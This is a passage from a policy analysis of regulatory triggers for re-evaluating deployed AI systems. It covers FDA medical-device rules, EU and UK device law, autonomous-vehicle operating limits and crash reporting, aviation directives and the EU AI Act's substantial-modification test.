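The manufacturer has changed nothing, so the 510(k) rule doesn't apply. If it has a PCCP that covers new scanners, it may retrain the model, but first it has to find out that the hospital bought them. Radiologists will notice many of the 50 extra cases on their own. Some of the other patients will return sicker a few days later, but their cases will become injury reports only if somebody suspects the software. The FDA recognises this gap, because it asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event.

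*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the same gap in the rules on manufacturers' quality systems. These rules require new verification after a design change, but the performance of generative AI can drift without one.

In its September 2025 request for comment, the FDA acknowledged that changes in patients, clinical practice and data can degrade a model. It added that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change.

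### Attempts to add a performance trigger

The FDA had already proposed a partial remedy in January 2025, in draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices. The draft recommended that manufacturers that rely on monitoring to control risks describe in their submissions how they will collect data, detect and assess changes in performance, respond to them and inform users. It did not set a threshold for when to act.

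The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as still to be written. It was on the B-list, for guidance that the agency intends to publish if it has the resources, while a final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for all medical devices was on the A-list. The agency thus gave planned changes a higher priority than monitoring devices that nobody has changed.

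Replies to the 2025 request proposed both verifiable events and statistical signals as reasons to re-evaluate a model. The family physicians' and radiologists' groups discussed earlier wanted re-evaluation after updates, new equipment and reported harm, and the RSNA also suggested control limits on performance measures. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers, the American Hospital Association argued that the existing routes to market leave gaps in monitoring after deployment and asked for monitoring in proportion to risk.

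These proposals differ in how easily a regulator could enforce them. An inspector can check from purchase records that a hospital bought a scanner in March. The inspector would need the diagnoses, the sampling method and the historical figures to check that sensitivity fell by three standard deviations. A workable compromise would be to make monitoring a duty that inspectors can verify. The manufacturer would have to label a set number of random cases each quarter and submit the results, and failing to do so would be an offence whatever the results were.

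The FDA may lack the power to impose such a duty on every manufacturer. Congress gave the agency 90 days from its 2026 budget becoming law to assess what new powers it would need to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want the agency to have new powers, while others consider the existing ones sufficient.

### Generative AI and updates by the supplier

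Generative models make the problem harder because they accept almost any question and can give different answers to the same one. The FDA asked for advice on how to regulate them in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 that does not propose any change in policy. Few products are affected so far. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, a narrow product supervised by clinicians that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

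The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this exchange and says it would save those companies money. Lenz is more sceptical because the FDA has allowed something similar on paper before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. The exchange would make the triggers for re-evaluation much more important, since patients would rely on them to catch problems that a larger study might have found before sale.

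The discussion paper describes three ways of monitoring, which detect different problems. In periodic re-benchmarking, the manufacturer repeats its pre-authorisation tests and checks the scores against the same thresholds. This can detect a change in the model but not in the patients, because unchanged software will score about the same on unchanged test questions even if a clinic now treats people unlike anyone in the benchmark.

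Clinicians can find such problems by reviewing a sample of real cases. Suppose independent doctors check 100 random answers a month, 2% of answers normally contain a serious error, and six or more errors in a month trigger a re-evaluation. The monthly false alarm rate is about 1.5%. If the error rate rises to 6%, the chance of triggering a re-evaluation is 56% in the first month and 91% within three months. This method can also detect a concept shift if the doctors apply current medical standards. The reviews take doctors' time every month, and the FDA has asked whether supervisory AI agents could do some of the monitoring, though an agent built on the same model as the device might overlook the same errors.

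The third method is to monitor for drift or declining performance. Monitoring only the inputs has the same strengths and weaknesses as the tests described earlier.

Many of these products will depend on a foundation model from another company, which may update the model on its own schedule. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the foundation model can influence which questions the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. An update by the supplier can therefore change the medical device without any action by the manufacturer. A rule that relies on manufacturers to assess changes to their own devices works only if they know about those changes.

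The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect these updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the supplier to keep an old version available and to announce a new one 60 days in advance. A technical control could be an automatic test. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced update. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, nightly testing would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the manufacturer would need a much stricter threshold or a sequential test.

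For updates that a manufacturer knows about, the discussion paper's options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation in advance, with PCCPs as one way to handle foreseeable changes. A supplier could also give the FDA confidential information in a voluntary master file, including a commitment to announce updates, but the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe. Suppliers have little reason to disclose such information, and the FDA asked what would make a voluntary file useful.

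The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports controls after sale in proportion to risk, but opposes letting a broad risk rating automatically trigger a particular type of review. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. But hospitals hold the diagnoses that show whether a model's answers were right, so a trigger based on performance requires hospitals to be obliged to share data, whoever has to act on the result.

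### The ECRI contract

An outside body could collect that data. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or any hospital names. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on 3 December.

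Data from several hospitals would help separate local problems from general ones. If a model deteriorates at one hospital with new scanners, that hospital can adjust its cut-offs. If it deteriorates everywhere in the same week, a software or supplier update is a more likely cause. However, the contract is to develop a framework, and nobody has yet announced what result would require a manufacturer to act.

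Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported in August that ECRI had also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI errors. By November, the network had begun to receive reports of these errors. Such a network can accept reports of near misses that the law doesn't require anyone to report to the FDA. Schabacker also advised hospitals to decide, before they buy a tool, who has the authority to intervene when it fails.

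### Significant changes in the EU and the UK

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify most medical software. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must tell its notified body if it plans substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve in advance any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The EU AI Act has separate rules on changes to AI systems.

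Products certified under the EU's older directives face a stricter test. They can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if the manufacturer does not significantly change their design or intended purpose. EU guidance MDCG 2020-3 classes a changed algorithm as a significant change, but usually not the correction of a software error. A manufacturer with an old certificate therefore has a strong reason to leave a deteriorating model as it is.

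Great Britain still uses rules based on the older directives, under which manufacturers report substantial changes to an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has agreed principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada. According to the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), a plan should include ways to detect a change that fails its performance criteria and to stop or reverse it. Under the principles, each country decides what legal effect a plan has.

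### Reports that fall due on a date

The EU relies more on scheduled reassessment than the United States does. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body has to reassess the device before renewing the certificate. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this limit.

Manufacturers must also write periodic safety update reports, at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher. In each report, the manufacturer reassesses the device's benefits and risks based on data from its use, and includes sales figures and an estimate of the number and characteristics of the people who use it. A manufacturer that estimates these characteristics carefully might notice that its patients have become older or sicker. Great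 Britain introduced similar reports on 16 June 2025, at the same intervals for these classes.

The EU regulation also requires each manufacturer to have a surveillance plan with "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefits and risks. The manufacturer chooses the indicators and thresholds. A notified body can check that the plan contains thresholds and object to unreasonable ones, which is easier than setting thresholds for every product itself.

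The table compares the main duties to report. The limits for manufacturers run from the day they learn of the event.

| Event | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the manufacturer has to take action | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 15 days, or 10 if the injury was unexpected |
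| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury | 30 days | 15 days |
| Correction or removal to reduce a risk | Within 10 working days of starting | Before starting, unless it is urgent |
| Increase in less serious incidents | No separate report | Report if the increase is statistically significant and could make the risks unacceptable |

### Trend reporting

The last row of the table is a statistical trigger that is already law. Article 88 of the EU regulation requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable risks to health. Manufacturers compare the incidents over a given period with the number they had foreseen. The surveillance plan must specify the statistical method and the length of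 the period in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test afterwards. Authorities can assess the report themselves and order the manufacturer to act. The British rules of 2025 impose a similar duty.

The EU definition of an incident includes any deterioration in a device's performance, whether or not it injures anyone. Additional pneumonias missed by a model could therefore count even if radiologists caught them all.

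The law doesn't prescribe a method, but a simple one assumes that incidents occur independently at a steady rate. If the manufacturer expects μ incidents in a quarter, the number that occur, X, follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k or more is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The manufacturer reports a trend when the count reaches the smallest k for which this probability is below 5%. With μ = 20, that is 29 incidents, and the chance of a false alarm is 3.4% a quarter, or about 13% a year. If the true rate doubles, the chance of reporting a trend in the first quarter is 97%. If it rises by half, the chance is only 60%. The expected number also has to grow with use, or a popular product will trigger a report simply because more hospitals have bought it.

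The trigger is much less sensitive when incidents go unreported. Suppose the same 20 incidents happen each quarter, but clinicians report only one in ten. The manufacturer then expects two reports, and the threshold is six. If the true incident rate doubles, the trigger has only a 21% chance of firing in the first quarter. A campaign encouraging clinicians to report more could also set off the trigger without any change in the device.

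A separate EU regulation for laboratory tests goes further. Its Article 83 also requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the device's stated performance, which includes its sensitivity and specificity. This is close to the test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose, since it compares errors in use with the errors measured before sale. The regulation would cover an AI that reads blood samples, but not one that reads X-rays. The manufacturer needs to know the correct results to count the erroneous ones, and a laboratory that sends a result to a family doctor may never learn the final diagnosis.

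## The case for acting on operating limits and accidents: road vehicles and aircraft

Transport regulators base their triggers on conditions and events that an operator can readily observe. A robotaxi company can tell when it is snowing and usually finds out quickly when one of its cars hits something, whereas a laboratory may never learn whether a blood result was right. Regulators approve a system for stated conditions, require it to detect when those conditions no longer hold, and require a report or an investigation after a serious event.

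Acting on operating limits is older than machine learning. An aircraft's flight manual lists the speeds, weights and weather conditions in which a crew may fly it. A pilot who encounters icing in an aircraft not approved for it must leave the area, even if the aircraft seems to be flying well.

### The operational design domain as a trigger

An automated car's corresponding limits are its operational design domain (ODD). Under draft United Nations rules, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer has to describe the geographic limits, the types and condition of the roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other traffic that the car may meet.

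An ODD works like a hand-written test for a shift in the inputs. The developer chooses measurable conditions c_1, …, c_k and a permitted range A_j for each, and the system may drive only while

c_1 ∈ A_1, c_2 ∈ A_2, …, c_k ∈ A_k.

If visibility must be at least 100 metres, a single reading of 80 metres sets off the trigger. This check requires no labels, reference sample or significance level.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system driving on a motorway to ask the driver to take over when it detects that it is about to leave its permitted conditions. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. When the system knows in advance where those conditions will end, such as at the end of the motorway, it has to make the request early enough for the car to stop in time. A vehicle without a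 driver has to reach a safe stop by itself.

Stopping when the car leaves its operating limits protects the people inside, but it doesn't lead to a re-evaluation. A car could stop for fog every morning for a year without anyone having to check whether its approval is still justified. A separate rule has to require someone to count and investigate the times the car leaves its limits.

The table compares an ODD limit with a statistical test on the car's images, such as a two-sample test on each month's data.

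| Change | ODD limit | Test on the data |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of fog thicker than the limit allows | Fires at once if the sensors recognise the fog | Probably misses it among a month of ordinary images |
| A trip one street beyond the approved area | Fires, even if the street looks like all the others | Doesn't fire unless the images differ |
| A new kind of electric scooter becomes common | Doesn't fire | May fire once there are enough scooters |
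| A camera lens slowly loses sharpness | Doesn't fire unless the limits cover image quality | Probably fires eventually |
| A new law changes what an existing road sign means | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

An ODD limit is most useful for brief, severe conditions. Suppose black ice affects 20 of a fleet's 10,000 trips in January. A random sample of 1,000 trips would contain about two of them, too few for a two-sample test to detect. An ODD limit could stop the car on all 20 trips. A latent density test on single images might also flag the ice, but an engineer or inspector couldn't tell from its score what was wrong.

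An ODD limit is only as reliable as the sensors that check it. Fog can blind the camera meant to measure visibility, and black ice is hard to see. A harmless shift, such as a trip to a new street that looks like familiar ones, can also trigger the limit.

A car can also encounter untested conditions without leaving its ODD. A wet road, a low sun and a crowd leaving a stadium may each be within the limits, although the system has never encountered all three together. Suppose an ODD covers ten conditions, such as light, rain and traffic density, and each can take four values. There are then 4^10, or about a million, possible combinations. If a company tested its cars for 50,000 miles, it would cover only about 5% of them, even if every mile covered a different combination.

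### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses crashes as its main trigger for action on automated vehicles. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and partial automation that a human driver must constantly supervise.

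A company must report a crash within five calendar days if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away (for automated driving systems only)

Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems must be reported by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage must also be reported if the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

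The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears through the press or a lawsuit. Suppose a robotaxi knocks down a cyclist on Monday, and the company sees a passer-by's online video of it on Tuesday. The five days begin on Tuesday, even if the company hasn't yet checked whether the video is genuine. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

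These criteria leave much less to the company's judgement than the FDA's question of whether a software change "could significantly affect" a device, because whether an airbag deployed is a matter of fact. But the order requires only a report. NHTSA decides whether to open a defect investigation, and the company doesn't have to retest its system in the meantime.

The order also excludes events that could reveal a problem early, such as near misses and minor bumps in which another driver dents a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage. It doesn't require companies to report how many miles their fleets have driven, so a rise in crashes may only mean that there are more cars on the road. The report form includes a question about whether the vehicle was within its ODD. The answer would help to show whether the approved limits are too wide, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

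NHTSA describes these crashes as a primary source of information about possible defects. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must recall them, which means telling NHTSA within five working days, notifying owners (normally within 60 days), and fixing the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. The remedy may be a software update, as when Waymo recalled its robotaxi software in December 2025 after cars had driven past stopped school buses.

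The five days run from the manufacturer's decision, so a slow inquiry can delay the recall. NHTSA holds that a manufacturer can't postpone the deadline by avoiding a conclusion that the evidence already supports, but the agency may need a long investigation to prove that a manufacturer has done this.

In the US, car manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Because there is no federal approval that could lapse when conditions change, the nearest federal equivalent to re-certification is a recall.

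### California's permits

California does require approval. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for automated vehicles and adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also opened the state to heavy automated lorries. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

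The rules themselves, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the ODD into a legal trigger. A company has to state its ODD and certify that it has designed its vehicles so that they can't drive themselves outside it. The company needs an amended permit before it makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation, type of road or geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
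- a new make or model of vehicle
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles an hour above the approved one
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog

The application must contain an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The company also has to drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the new ODD, or 250,000 for heavy lorries. It can't make the change until the DMV approves. A fleet of 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish 25,000 miles in five days. That is far too few miles to show how often the cars cause serious injuries.

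The list leaves out new driving software. A company could replace the network that recognises pedestrians without an amended permit if its cars kept to the same streets, speeds and hours. The DMV can, however, suspend a company that takes more than ten business days to report a change to the information in its application. The FDA's rule has the opposite gap, because it covers a retrained pneumonia model but not a hospital's new scanners. A regulator that wanted to cover changes to both the model and the conditions in which it is used would need both rules.

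The DMV can also demand information after a vehicle leaves its ODD, a system failure, or a credible report from the public. The company has to reply within a reasonable time, or sooner if there may be an imminent hazard. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Companies also report their miles every quarter, so the DMV can calculate rates per mile that the federal reports alone don't provide.

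A permit has no expiry date. If the DMV finds an unreasonable risk, it can suspend or revoke the permit with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the hazard is imminent. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits under the earlier rules in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. It can now also restrict the number of vehicles, the area, the hours or the weather in which they operate, and it lifts the restriction once the company has shown how it fixed the problem. Because approvals are written in physical terms, the DMV can take a system that drives badly in the rain off wet roads and leave it on dry ones while the company investigates.

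### UN rules on software updates and automated driving

Many countries outside North America approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, but a software update can change a vehicle after approval. UN Regulation No. 156 has been in force since 2021. It requires the manufacturer to assess and record, before releasing any update, whether the update affects an approved system, such as the brakes or the lane keeping. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which decides whether the existing approval still holds, needs an extension, or requires new tests. An identification number in the vehicle lets an inspector check which approved software it contains. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its update process, and the certificate is valid for at most three years.

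As with the FDA's rule, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change matters, but an auditor has checked its process for doing so.

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved newer rules, for fully automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The other version, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries then start their own procedures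 to put all or part of it into national law.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Under the draft, as Sidley describes it, the manufacturer must monitor its systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and use the findings to revise its list of hazards. An accident can therefore lead to a review of the safety case that supports the approval.

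The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As originally adopted, it required manufacturers to notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within a month on certain occurrences that they must remedy, and submit a report every year. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed amendment to Regulation No. 157, which covers lane-keeping systems. Under the amendment, manufacturers would report critical incidents to the approval authority, which would then have 14 days to enter any remedial action in a shared database, so that countries that had recognised the approval would learn of the problem.

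Work on the rules continues. In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles was seeking three more years for its expert group to deal with remaining items, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, GlobalAutoRegs reports. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on topics for new guidance, which may include safety cases and data monitoring. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) described the safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

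### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes continued performance a condition of approval. To authorise a vehicle, the government must find that it can drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances, which amount to an ODD. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. If the streets change and the vehicle can no longer drive safely and legally on them, the company is in breach even if it hasn't changed the software.

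The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the test or commits a traffic infraction, or if the company fails to meet its obligations. The government can also fine the company or order it to fix the problem. The Act doesn't set a number of accidents or a drop in performance that obliges the government to act, and it leaves many reporting details and deadlines to later regulations. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

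The Act also adds scrutiny that doesn't depend on the company. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, and specialist inspectors can investigate individual incidents. As in aviation, the inspectors look for causes and don't assign blame, which makes it easier for engineers to speak openly.

### Changes, directives and investigations in aviation

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and any later design change is either minor or major. Under both US and European rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. This default favours scrutiny, because a company has to be able to justify calling a change minor.

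| Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor design change | Before the change enters service | Usually a design organisation that the authority has approved | Evidence that the design still complies |
| Major design change | Before the change enters service | Usually the aviation authority | Evidence, tests and a new approval; a new type certificate if the change is extensive enough |
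| Safety occurrence on the EU's mandatory list | 72 hours for the person who notices it, then 72 hours for the organisation | The organisation assesses the risk | If it finds a risk, first results within 30 days and final results normally within three months |
| Failure or defect on the US list for manufacturers | 24 hours after the manufacturer establishes it | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An investigation and, if necessary, a design change |
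| Unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | Set in each airworthiness directive | The FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Operators inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft |
| Accident or serious incident | Immediate notification | An independent investigation body | A public report, if possible within 12 months, with safety recommendations |

An airworthiness directive is stronger than a recall. A US car owner can usually ignore a recall letter and keep driving, but nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with a directive.

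In 2025, a single event led to action on about 6,000 aircraft in 29 days. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one version of a flight-control computer. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, with a narrow exception for flights to a repair site.

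The computer ran conventional software, but the reasoning also applies to machine learning. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a failure in one vehicle is evidence about all of them. The conditions that caused the failure may be much rarer elsewhere, and in that case a regulator could start by restricting driving in the affected places or weather.

Aviation authorities also collect reports of events that hurt nobody. The EU's list of reportable events includes near collisions and significant malfunctions, and the law protects people who report honest mistakes. These reports give the authorities many more cases to learn from than accidents alone.

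### EASA's proposals for machine learning

EASA's 2024 concept paper describes how the agency would approve machine-learning systems that assist or work with a human. It assumes that the developer finishes training before approval and that the model then stays fixed. Retraining the model would be a change to the design, so the minor and major categories would apply. EASA published a first formal rule proposal for comment in November 2025.

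The paper calls for developers to define an ODD for the model as well as for the aircraft. In service, the system should check that the range and distribution of its inputs stay within this domain, and alert its users if they don't. This combines an ODD limit with the kind of statistical test described in earlier sections.

Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and EASA approves it for daylight, visibility above five kilometres and approach angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. A range check would catch an approach at night but not a month of approaches at dusk to wet runways at the shallowest permitted angle, since each reading is within its range. A distribution check could flag those approaches because that combination of conditions was rare in the training data, but neither check would detect a wrong output on an ordinary-looking approach.

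EASA therefore also wants data on how the system performs in service. Before approval, the developer should decide what to record and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that its design assumptions still hold. It then has to look for declining performance and resolve any problems it finds. The concept paper leaves the developer to propose these numbers, which EASA can reject during certification.

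### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, applies the same idea to every part of a safety case. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer true or no longer has enough evidence. The developer then has to find out why and correct the system or the argument.

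An indicator can track what the vehicle does, such as how often it passes within a metre of a cyclist, or test an assumption about the world. Suppose a developer assumes in its safety case that cars meet debris in their lane at most once every 10,000 miles, and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a week. The developer should then expect no more than ten encounters a week on average. Some weeks will exceed ten by chance, and weekly checks give many opportunities for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be well above ten. If encounters occur independently and average ten a week, an alarm set at 21 or more has about an 8% chance of going off falsely in a year. If debris then becomes twice as common, the alarm has a 44% chance of going off in the first week and a 90% chance within four weeks.

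Such an indicator can prompt a re-evaluation before any crash, even if the cars have never left their ODD. It can also detect a concept shift if it measures the result of the car's decisions. For example, if the meaning of a road sign changed, a count of traffic violations would rise once somebody had updated the definition of a violation. But developers can only measure an assumption they have thought of, and a count of debris would leave out any that the car fails to notice.

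UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It lets the developer set the thresholds and doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator when an indicator crosses one. California already requires a safety case, so it could ask companies to file their indicators and report every crossing within, say, ten days. An inspector could then compare the dates in a company's logs with the dates of its reports before the problem caused a crash.

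## Triggers in the EU AI Act and for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act covers hiring software, credit assessment and medical devices in a single text, so its triggers are more general than those in a rule for cars, which can refer to airbags and fog. The strictest triggers apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products that need outside safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

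These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems that go on sale before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Like the EU's rule for old medical device certificates, this exemption discourages companies from fixing a deteriorating system.

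### Substantial modifications

In the European Commission's online AI Act Explorer, Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. Under Article 43, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. The 2026 amendment also changed Article 43, but the Explorer doesn't yet show the new wording.

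For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a notified body. After a substantial modification, the provider of a hiring model therefore re-evaluates it without needing an outside body to decide whether it may stay in use.

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. This resembles a PCCP, but the FDA has to authorise a PCCP, while the provider of a hiring model approves its own plan. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but avoids repeat assessments later.

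Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, this is probably a substantial modification. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist, or a new version of the language model inside the system is harder to classify. Each can change who gets an interview, and whether it counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the initial assessment covered.

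Several minor updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for this, but wants to exempt routine updates so that the rule doesn't discourage companies from improving their systems. Schnurr's paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule.

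If another company makes the modification, it becomes the new provider and has to do the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the first provider must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The first provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

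### Whether drift alone counts as a modification

Suppose a hiring model ranks applicants well in 2028. By 2030 most applicants write their CVs with a chatbot, and the model no longer distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. The model itself hasn't changed, and the Act doesn't explicitly settle whether the provider has to repeat the conformity assessment.

A broad reading would start from Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs which may affect the compliance" of a high-risk system. A change in the CVs could affect compliance, because the Act requires high-risk systems to stay accurate throughout their life. The definition of intended purpose also includes the "specific context and conditions of use". If the provider's documentation describes CVs that people write themselves, one could argue that the conditions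 of use have changed, and therefore the intended purpose has too.

The narrow reading relies on the definition of a substantial modification, which requires "a change to an AI system". Article 3 defines input data separately, as data that the system receives or acquires, so different inputs don't change the system. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which stay the same when the applicants change. The recital's examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture, are both technical changes. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't add obligations to it.

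Schnurr describes a case that fits the narrow reading. A hospital uses several AI systems in sequence. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first system's provider releases an update it had planned in advance. The second system then receives risk scores with a different distribution and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Schnurr treats this as a change in the risk of the combined systems that may occur without a substantial modification of any single one.

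The narrow reading fits the text better. The provider still can't ignore the drift, because Article 20 requires corrective action if the provider has reason to think its system no longer meets the requirements. But retraining the model may then count as a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it, which creates the same disincentive as the FDA's rules.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. The guidelines could offer a compromise by asking providers to state measurable conditions of use, much like an ODD. For example, a provider might state that it had tested its hiring model only on applicants for shop jobs in three countries. An inspector could then check whether a company had used the model in a fourth country.

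### Monitoring and incident reports

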